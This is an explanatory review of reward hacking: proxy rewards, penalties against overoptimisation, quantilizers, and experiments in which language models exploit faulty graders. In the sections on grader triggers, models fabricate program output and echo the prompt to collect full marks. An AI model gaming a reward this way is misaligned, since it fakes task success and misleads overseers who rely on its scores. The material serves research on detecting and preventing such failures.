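This changes if the robot can act at random, because the proxy then ranks some policies in the wrong order. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. Cleaning the whole house with probability 1/6, and otherwise doing nothing, has a lower true return of 0.5 but a higher proxy return of 0.33.

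The same construction works very generally. It mixes a policy that is best under both rewards with one that is worst under both. (If either policy doesn't exist, the rewards already disagree about some pair.) For any third policy, one mixture matches its true return and one matches its proxy return. For example, cleaning only the kitchen has the same true return as a mixture that cleans the whole house a third of the time, and the same proxy return as never cleaning. If the two mixtures differ, the true reward and the proxy disagree about whether any mixture between them is better than the third policy. So a pair of rewards can avoid such a disagreement only if they rank all policies identically, as in the maze, or if one of them gives every policy the same return.

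This argument assumes the agent can toss a coin at the start of a run and stick to the outcome. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that make a new choice at every step. The result still holds if we consider only policies close to the best one, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in the same situation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a more general proof, which also covers agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment.

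Skalse and colleagues showed, however, that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies with at least two different visit counts. The 2026 paper adds a condition they had missed, that the visit counts must not all lie on one line.

We therefore learn very little about a proxy by showing that it is hackable. One action with too high a reward is nearly always enough to make a proxy hackable, unless other rewards offset it, and the two policies that demonstrate this might differ in true return by a millionth of a point. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest ignoring pairs of policies whose true returns differ by less than some threshold.

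They also note that some reversals are irrelevant to training. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would have a very high true return and a low proxy return, so it would form a hackable pair with a robot that just washes the dishes. But no one expects a robot to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so training will not move the robot from the better behaviour to the worse one.

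### Doing worse than the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues object that this definition rules out almost every proxy anyone would use. They require only the correlation under a base policy described earlier. They say hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy, so a mediocre result that still improves on the base policy doesn't count.

A proxy with one overpaid action can correlate strongly with the true reward and still be hacked. Suppose an agent takes a single action, and that the base policy chooses as follows:

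| Action | Frequency under the base policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Useless | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Overpaid | 1% | 0 | 2 |

The correlation r between the proxy reward and the true reward is 0.92. But a policy that maximises the proxy always takes the over-rewarded action, and its true return is 0, compared with 0.5 for the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how badly such a change can turn out:

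(true gain) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the visit frequencies have moved. It equals the average, over the new policy's visits, of the ratio of each action's new frequency in each situation to its old frequency, minus 1. The bound applies only if the base policy sometimes does everything that the new policy does.

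If the policy always takes the over-rewarded action, χ² is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99, and the bound allows a true loss of up to 1.02 standard deviations, while the actual loss is 1. If it always takes the good action, χ² is 1, and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.59 standard deviations, while the actual gain is 1.

The bound gives a reason to maximise the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²). In the example λ is 0.198, so always taking the wrongly rewarded action scores 2 − 1.97 = 0.03, while always taking the good action scores 0.80. The penalty leaves the error in the reward function, but the best policy under this objective takes the wrongly rewarded action only about 8% of the time and the good action about 92%, for a true return of 0.92.

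Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments. In the traffic simulator, a policy trained on average speed alone blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but left cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of some decisions, and the diabetes treatment proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. In a small grid world, a robot meant to water tomatoes could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appeared watered. For the chatbot, a large reward model stood in for the true reward, and a smaller one was the proxy.

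The table gives median true returns, and higher is better. The traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands. KL divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, is the usual choice for training chatbots.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on action probabilities | χ² penalty on visit frequencies | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
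| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every time, optimising the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, and optimising it with the penalty on visit frequencies did better. The penalised policy achieved 86% of the gain available from training on the true reward in the diabetes simulator, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator. These results are for the best penalty strength in each environment, which a designer who can't measure the true reward would have trouble finding.

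The diabetes simulator also shows why visit frequencies matter more than individual actions. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's action probabilities. Over time, though, the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. (For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.)

An agent that performs worse than the base policy isn't necessarily harmful. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed one. By that standard, an agent could be worse than the policy it replaced and still be better than having no agent. It could also improve on a harmful policy and remain harmful.

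### Exploitable directions

A single bad case should be judged by whether it reveals an *exploitable direction*, which is a policy change within the optimiser's reach that raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. For example, each extra detour by the bicycle adds 1 to the proxy return, subtracts 2 from the true return, and requires only a step back and a step forward.

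The maze has no such direction, because a detour into the dead end also lowers the proxy return. A proxy can also rise without any true loss. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised a model's pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. The higher score was misleading, but the model's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

The hardest part is establishing which policies an optimiser can reach. If it could make any small change to a policy, then by the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, nearly every imperfect proxy would be exploitable in some direction. But real optimisers are limited by their starting point, budget and search method, and Wahi distinguishes the policies a method can represent from those it will find.

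He illustrates the difference with five possible outputs and two faulty proxies. The starting policy has an average true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs. A flexible optimiser, which can shift probability freely among the outputs, first raises the average true reward to 0.67 but lowers it to 0.40 as optimisation pressure increases. A restricted optimiser, which can only shift probability along one fixed pattern, ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate entirely on the output that the proxy overrates most. The other proxy overrates a worthless output that the starting policy already produces half the time. With this proxy, the restricted optimiser ends at 0.04, so its restriction doesn't protect it from an error on a common output.

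A few wrong rewards can cause an entire failure. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a proxy reward function that produces a very bad policy and ask people to compare that policy's runs with a reference policy's runs. Where people disagree with the proxy, the method mainly lowers the reward for the behaviour they rejected, since most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method produced good policies with far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch required.

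## How much can one overrated answer matter once the reward is optimised?

The bicycle could collect its bonus many times in one run, but a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt gets only one reward for it. An overrated answer therefore does more harm only if optimisation makes the chatbot give it more often. An answer that the base policy gives once in 10,000 attempts can stay almost that rare or replace nearly all other answers, depending on how hard we optimise.

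### From rare to common

The simplest way to optimise a reward is *best-of-n sampling*. The base policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the user sees the one with the highest reward. Suppose that a bad answer has the highest reward of all, and that the base policy gives it with probability p. Each sample misses it with probability 1 − p, so all n samples miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The user therefore sees it with probability

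1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model gives an overrated answer with probability 1 in 10,000, and the reward function scores that answer above all others, best-of-n sampling selects it 0.16% of the time for n = 16 and 63% of the time for n = 10,000. The size of the scoring error doesn't change these probabilities as long as the overrated answer still ranks first.

Training changes the policy itself. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, equal to λ times the KL divergence. If π₀(y) is the base policy's probability of answer y, π(y) is the new probability and r(y) is the reward, training maximises

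Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

To find the best policy, let π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then r(y) equals λ ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ ln Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

λ ln Z − λ Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π\*(y)).

The policy cannot change the first term. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π\*, which is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this standard result to simulate training by reweighting a fixed set of answers.

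Now suppose that all the other answers have the same reward and the bad one is ahead by aλ. Its new probability is

p exp(a) / (1 − p + p exp(a)).

With p at 1 in 10,000, a lead of a = 5 raises the bad answer's probability to 1.5%, and a lead of 12 raises it to 94%. The probability reaches one half when exp(a) = (1 − p)/p, or at a lead of about ln(1/p) = 9.2. It rises abruptly around that point, from 10% at a lead of 7 to 86% at 11. If the other answers' rewards vary, the bad answer needs a larger lead over their average to reach the same probability, because the higher-reward answers among them gain probability too.

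| Probability under the base policy | Best of 16 | Best of 10,000 | Penalised training, lead of 5 | Penalised training, lead of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 100% | 60% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 63% | 1.5% | 94% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 1.0% | 0.015% | 14% |

In practice the penalty is often weak. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots with λ = 0.05 in *RewardBench 2*. At that strength, the best policy would give the one-in-10,000 answer half the probability if its reward were only 0.46 higher than that of the other answers.

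But training may stop well before it reaches that policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simplified model of training that wrong rewards have little effect at first if they affect only answers that start out rare enough. This guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues. With the largest possible reward error and features of length 1, the theorem guarantees that the error's effect on the policy stays below one percentage point for one unit of the paper's training time only if the affected answers have an initial probability below 1 in 2.2 million. For two units, the probability must be below 1 in 49 billion. The bound is cautious, so a one-in-10,000 answer may also stay rare for some time, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

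For long answers, p should be the total probability of all answers with the same flaw. Any particular 300-word answer is extremely unlikely, but if the reward model overrates flattery, p is the probability of getting any flattering answer.

Attacking a reward model can turn up bad cases that the chatbot would almost never produce. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for strings that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored highly. Their best string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chatbot Llama 7B-chat, so best-of-n sampling would need around 10⁵⁸² samples to find it. Raising the string's probability to 1% would require a KL divergence of 13.35, more than the 9.2 needed to make a one-in-10,000 answer certain, and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The string shows that the reward model makes mistakes, but on its own it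 would have practically no effect on training.

### Capping the increase

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to limit how common any action can become. Her *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, ranks the base policy's actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. This multiplies the probability of each action in the top fraction by 1/q and reduces the rest to zero. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's. With q = 0.1, an answer that the base policy gives one time in 10,000 can become at most ten times as common, however badly the reward model overrates it.

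Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q, because an answer that has probability p in a single sample has probability at most np of appearing in n samples. The quantilizer is the best policy among those that satisfy a given limit of this kind.

The limit is a multiple of the base policy's expected loss, so it is useful only if the base policy is fairly safe. If the base policy has a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million, its expected loss is $100, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise that to $1,000. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to hope that the base policy's expected loss is low when it imitates the designer. Designers may forget some failures when they write a reward, but they should remember the mistakes they often make themselves, so a policy that imitates them should rarely cause the failures they forgot.

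Taylor's method also does poorly when an agent makes many decisions in a row. Ten decisions with q = 0.1 could make a particular harmful sequence 10 billion times as likely as under the base policy.

### The optimiser's curse

The calculations so far assumed one large error, but a learned reward model is slightly wrong about almost every answer. Even if its errors average zero over all answers, they average above zero over the answers an optimiser selects, because a positive error makes an answer more likely to be selected. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where the chosen project tends to be worth less than estimated.

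Suppose a company is choosing among three projects that are all worth zero, and its estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so if the company picks that project, it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* points out that with 30 such projects, the average disappointment is about 2.

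The effect shrinks when the projects really differ. If their true values are 1 apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the company picks the best project 73% of the time. If they are 3 apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The original paper gave the first disappointment as 0.22, an error in the simulation that Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed in a published correction.)

The company can be disappointed even if it chose well. Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and moving noisier estimates further. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the prior expectations are the same, this lowers what the company expects from the top project without changing which project ranks first.

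The same is true of a reward model whose errors are independent of quality. Suppose that true quality and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-reward answer of 16 then has an average reward 2.50 above the mean, half from true quality and half from error. Its true quality is therefore 1.25 above the mean on average, compared with 1.77 under a perfect reward model. The errors reduce the gain, but true quality still rises with n, so a different kind of error is needed to explain why optimisation sometimes makes answers worse.

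### When true reward starts to fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of this decline, using GPT-3 models. Human judgements were too expensive, so they treated one large reward model as the true reward and used its preferences to train smaller ones as proxies. As they optimised a proxy, the true reward first rose and then fell. They fitted the following curves, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy and α and β depend on the proxy:

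best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base policy's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With n samples, that divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly. If the true reward peaked at n = 100, it would take about 5 million samples per prompt to lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula to results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. At n = 60,000, a top-scoring answer with a base probability of 1 in 10,000 would be selected 99.8% of the time.

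Independent, normally distributed errors can't produce this decline, as the example with 16 answers showed. Gao and colleagues attribute the proxy's failures mainly to answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. A KL penalty didn't improve the true reward reached at a given divergence and acted much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings.

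A similar curve appears even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, and uses GPT-4's verdicts in place of the true reward.

Aouad and colleagues ask how far to optimise with a given amount of preference data. In their model, answers have normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy with a KL divergence of K can't gain more than σ√(2K), and that M comparisons can't support a gain of more than roughly σ√(2 ln M). So past a divergence of about ln M, further optimisation can't find more true reward and may just exploit errors.

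They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M). For their smallest proxy, with noise-free labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest true reward, although ln M did nearly as well at 99.0%. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%.

### Rare errors of enormous size

Kwa and colleagues show that the reward model's errors can have a large influence even when the KL divergence is small, if those errors have a *heavy-tailed* distribution. In such a distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than at any exponential rate.

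Suppose the proxy overrates an answer by more than t with probability 1/t². Errors above 1 million then occur with probability one in a trillion and average 2 million. A policy that gives such answers once in 100,000 attempts raises its average proxy reward by about 20, yet its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.00015. Its true reward hardly changes, because it behaves like the base policy the rest of the time. A policy could reach any proxy reward at any divergence above zero by using still larger and rarer errors.

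This doesn't work if the probability of an error above t falls like exp(−t). Raising the average proxy reward by 20 through such errors takes a divergence of at least about 17, however large the errors are. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty makes true reward rise without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward is light-tailed but has no upper limit.

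The two reward models examined seemed light-tailed, though one gave ambiguous results on random text. A bounded reward rules out heavy tails. But errors in real reward models probably aren't independent of quality, so light tails alone don't make a reward model safe to optimise.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the better answer the higher reward. Suppose a reward model's only mistake is to rank the one-in-10,000 answer first. Only about 0.02% of answer pairs drawn from the base policy include that answer, so the reward model's accuracy on such pairs is at least 99.98%. A test with 7,000 randomly drawn answers has a 50% chance of missing the bad one. Yet if the bad answer has a lead of 12 units, penalised training would produce a policy that gives it 94% of the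 time.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between rewards. Dividing every reward by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but shrinks a lead of 12 units to 1.2, and the best policy then gives the leading answer only 0.03% of the time. Smaller gaps protect against an overrated answer, but they also slow learning when the leading answer is good. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal rewards to all the answers the policy is likely to produce.

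They also trained a small language model with six reward models, one of which ranked every pair correctly but had its rewards squeezed together. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, 0.83 with the variance of the rewards, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. Six models is a small sample, and the researchers had built one of them to make this point. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, where an inaccurate model could make the true reward level off early or fall.

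For best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the rewards, a perfectly accurate reward model is always best. Benchmarks also seem to predict best-of-n results better than they predict the results of policy training. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between scores on their benchmark and performance with n = 16. When they trained policies with 17 of the reward models, the benchmark was mainly useful for identifying the weak ones, and models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they started from a different model than the policy did, such as another fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1.

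Other recent results are mostly less encouraging. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and found that accuracy correlated at less than 0.4 with the gain in true reward, and sometimes negatively. Ignoring mistakes on answers whose reward was below the policy's average, which training rarely moves towards, usually raised the correlations, but they stayed below 0.4. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, the rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for training. *R-Align* (2026), which studies reward models that explain their verdicts, reports a correlation of 0.37 for accuracy on one benchmark, but 0.95 for a score that also checks the explanations. Accuracy on that benchmark varied only between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for it to predict much.

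Some reward errors even speed up learning. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all the others −1. The policy was initially more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one. Trained on the true rewards, it got stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. When the researchers changed the mediocre answer's reward to −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

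## What happens when a language model is trained on a grader that makes mistakes?

Many language models now learn from graders that give only two marks, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The grader is a program that compares the model's final answer to a maths problem with an answer key, or runs the model's code against tests. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. These graders still make mistakes. One that compares text may reject 0.5 because the key has 1/2, and one that relies on incomplete tests may pass buggy code. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such mistakes and conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

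A grader's errors can be random or systematic. A *random* error is equally likely for every right answer, and equally likely for every wrong one. A *systematic* error depends on some further feature of the answer, such as its format or a word it contains. A critic who finds one wrong answer that the grader marked 1 usually can't tell which kind of error it is.

### Why random errors don't reward wrong answers

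A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. Let FPR be the share of wrong answers that it accepts and FNR the share of right answers that it rejects. A wrong answer then has an expected reward of FPR, and a right one has an expected reward of 1 − FNR. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

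FPR × (1 − c) + (1 − FNR) × c = FPR + J × c,

where J = 1 − FPR − FNR. Statisticians call J Youden's index.

If a grader has a 10% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate, J is 0.7. The expected reward is 0.10 for a wrong answer and 0.80 for a right one. A model that answers a fraction *a* of questions correctly has an expected reward of 0.10 + 0.70*a*, which rises with *a*. So a model can't raise its expected reward by becoming less accurate, even if a critic can collect thousands of the grader's false positives.

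Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for GRPO, a common training method. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. Subtracting the average removes the constant FPR, so right answers have an average advantage J/σ higher than wrong ones, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the answers are right, the gap is 1/0.5 = 2 with a perfect grader and 0.7/0.497 = 1.41 with the grader in the example.

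In their simplest model, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p falls towards zero. If J is zero, the reward no longer pushes p in either direction and it merely drifts. If J is negative, wrong answers earn more than right ones on average, and p rises towards one. Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python under different amounts of random error, and its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

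They conclude that random errors change how fast the model learns but not the eventual outcome, as long as J is positive. By their estimate, a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. Their formulas also show that the slowdown can grow late in training. With a perfect grader, p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps, but with any false negatives it falls only in proportion to 1/t. Late in training, reducing the remaining wrong answers a hundredfold therefore takes ten times as many steps with a perfect grader and a hundred times as many with false negatives. False positives alone don't have this effect, because a model that is nearly always right produces few wrong answers for the grader to accept.

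### How much random error can training tolerate?

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B model on 57,000 maths problems. They reversed the reward for every answer to a randomly chosen share of the questions. With 40% of questions reversed, J is only 0.2, but the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for a model trained without errors. With 50% reversed, J is zero, and training failed.

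Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found similar tolerance for grader errors in code in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each, and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. Without errors, the average reward late in training was 0.890 out of 1. It stayed within one percentage point of that at every tested error rate up to 20%, and was two points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the change at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

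Performance was clearly worse at a 40% error rate. The best score in each run averaged 0.817, compared with 0.900 without errors. At 50%, where the test results were pure noise, the average was 0.599, still above the untrained model's 0.487. Training could still teach the format because Plesner and colleagues had left intact a penalty for failing to put the answer in a code block.

Reversing the grades of a whole group does relatively little damage because it only flips the sign of every advantage in the group. With an error rate of e, the expected advantage is (1 − 2e) times its normal size, so at a 20% error rate it keeps its sign and 60% of its size. Reversing the grades of individual answers scrambles the ranking within the group. With 10% errors, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.891 when Plesner and colleagues reversed whole groups and 0.864 when they reversed single answers. Lv and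 colleagues had instead expected that reversing single answers would hardly matter. Most of Plesner and colleagues' comparisons of this kind used only one or two runs, so the question isn't settled.

### Where the tolerance ends

Real training runs have a fixed budget, so grader errors that slow learning can also lower the final score. Gupta and Joshi report that in the Python experiment by Rad and colleagues, training with a grader whose J was 0.3 led to a score of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a perfect grader. They also describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, in which training had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Random errors in those experiments lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

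Such a penalty can make the loss permanent. Under the penalised objective described earlier, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(J/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the model starts at 50% accuracy and λ is 0.5, the best policy is 88% accurate with a perfect grader but only 60% accurate when J is 0.2, however long training lasts.

Some models also fail much sooner than expected from J. According to Gupta and Joshi, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute Llama's low tolerance to weak reasoning ability before training.

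The opposite result is harder to explain. A reward that ignores the answer has a J of zero, so it shouldn't teach anything. But when Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations:

- The training algorithm limits how far one update can change an answer's probability, and this limit may strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Shao and colleagues favour this explanation.
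- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, where random or wrong rewards brought only marginal and unstable gains.
- Strong models may improve under almost any reward, since some models outside the Qwen family also gained.

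*Mirage or Method?* (2025) fits the third explanation, and perhaps the second. Random rewards worked reasonably well for Qwen2.5-7B in maths, where it was already strong, but didn't meaningfully improve Llama-3.1-8B's maths performance. They improved neither model on difficult logic puzzles.

Whichever explanation is right, a higher test score doesn't prove that the reward was informative. This also weakens some of the evidence for tolerance, because much of it comes from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use Qwen.

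Errors in an answer key also differ from the random errors in these experiments, because a wrong answer in the key is wrong every time the question comes up. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost every answer in the key was wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests that they learned the wrong answers. Zhu and Kang, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, also put models' own wrong answers in the key. Compared with training on correct answers, average scores were 1.5 points lower when 10% of the answers were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were.

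### Errors with a trigger

A model can't learn to exploit a grader's random errors, because no feature of a wrong answer makes the grader more likely to accept it. But a systematic error has a *trigger*, a feature of the answer that causes the error, and the model may learn to produce that feature.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by planting errors in a perfect grader. They chose sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, so they could compare the reward the model received with its true accuracy throughout training. One error made the grader accept any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and another did the same for "python". Others made it accept answers close to the right number, or reject right answers that used a common formatting symbol. For comparison, they trained models on graders with random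 errors.

The table gives the percentage of 500 new sums that each trained model answered correctly, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

| Grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers with the formatting symbol | 85.2 | 93.0 |
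| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three patterns. In a *delay*, accuracy rises more slowly but ends near the level a perfect grader would produce. In a *plateau*, it stops rising well below that level. In a *collapse*, it eventually falls.

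The systematic false negatives caused only delays. A model that loses reward for using a symbol can stop using it and go on learning arithmetic. Models adapted even when the grader rejected every right answer in English, which at first meant nearly all right answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

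The word "Certainly" caused a plateau. The model learned to open with it and then mostly reasoned correctly. But once every answer in a group contains the word, every answer gets a reward of 1, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Training also plateaued with the grader that accepted near misses, which was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50.

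With "python", the model learned the behaviour that usually goes with the word, though it could also have just added the word to its usual answer. It wrote a short program, didn't run it, and made up the output. One made-up answer to the sum above was −33.054, when the right answer is 79.637. The grader gave these made-up answers full marks, and the model lost the ability to do the sums.

### What separates a plateau from a collapse?

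To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues measured how each trigger relates to true success before training. They compute the advantage each answer would have under a perfect grader. A trigger's *conditional advantage* is the average of these advantages over the answers that contain it. For example, if one of four answers to a question is right, it has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. A trigger that appears in the right answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0.58 in this group, while one that appears only in wrong answers has −0.58.

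They then used three-word phrases as triggers and trained a separate OLMo model for each one. All the phrases appeared in between 5% and 15% of the untrained model's answers. These four show the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% | Plateau |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% | Plateau |
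| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | Collapse |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Little effect |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage tends to appear in right answers, so it spreads as the model improves, even if it starts out rare. Eventually most answers contain it, and learning stalls. But the phrase is part of a good habit. For example, a model rewarded for "to the result" writes "add 740.756 to the result" and usually adds correctly.

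A phrase with a negative conditional advantage is part of a bad habit, and how common it is at the start of training matters a great deal. Rewarding "Reason step by", which came from the prompt's instructions, taught the model to repeat the prompt over and over without answering. "Let me verify" had about the same conditional advantage but was half as common at the start, and it disappeared during training.

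"Let me verify" disappeared even though the grader gave it full marks every time. Right answers also earned full marks, and they were probably more common. Training changes habits that many answers share, so as the model moved towards the style of its right answers, it presumably moved away from the style in which the phrase appeared.

Lv and colleagues tried a more extreme case in which the reward ignored correctness altogether. They rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B with 0.025 each time it used one of 40 phrases such as "First, I need to", up to a total of 1. The phrases came from a model trained on correct rewards, so they were associated with good reasoning. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 70.2%, nearly as high as with correct rewards, then fell because the model kept going back over its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer.

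### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

If false positives have a trigger, the false positive rate depends on how often the model produces that trigger. The "python" grader accepted very few wrong answers at first because the untrained model rarely used the word, so its J was close to 1. Once every answer contains the trigger, the grader accepts everything, so FPR is 1, FNR is 0 and J is 0. The same is true of the "Certainly" grader, so J at the end of training doesn't distinguish a model with 64.3% accuracy from one with 0.6%.

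A grader with fewer errors can produce a worse model. Egashira and colleagues changed the grader that accepted near misses on either side of the right number so that it accepted them on only one side. This removed some false positives and added none, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided grader taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

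How reliably the trigger works also matters. When the grader accepted wrong answers with "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the word at all. A wrong answer containing "python" gets as much reward as a right one when the trigger always works, but only half as much on average at 50%, so the model can still get more reward by learning arithmetic.

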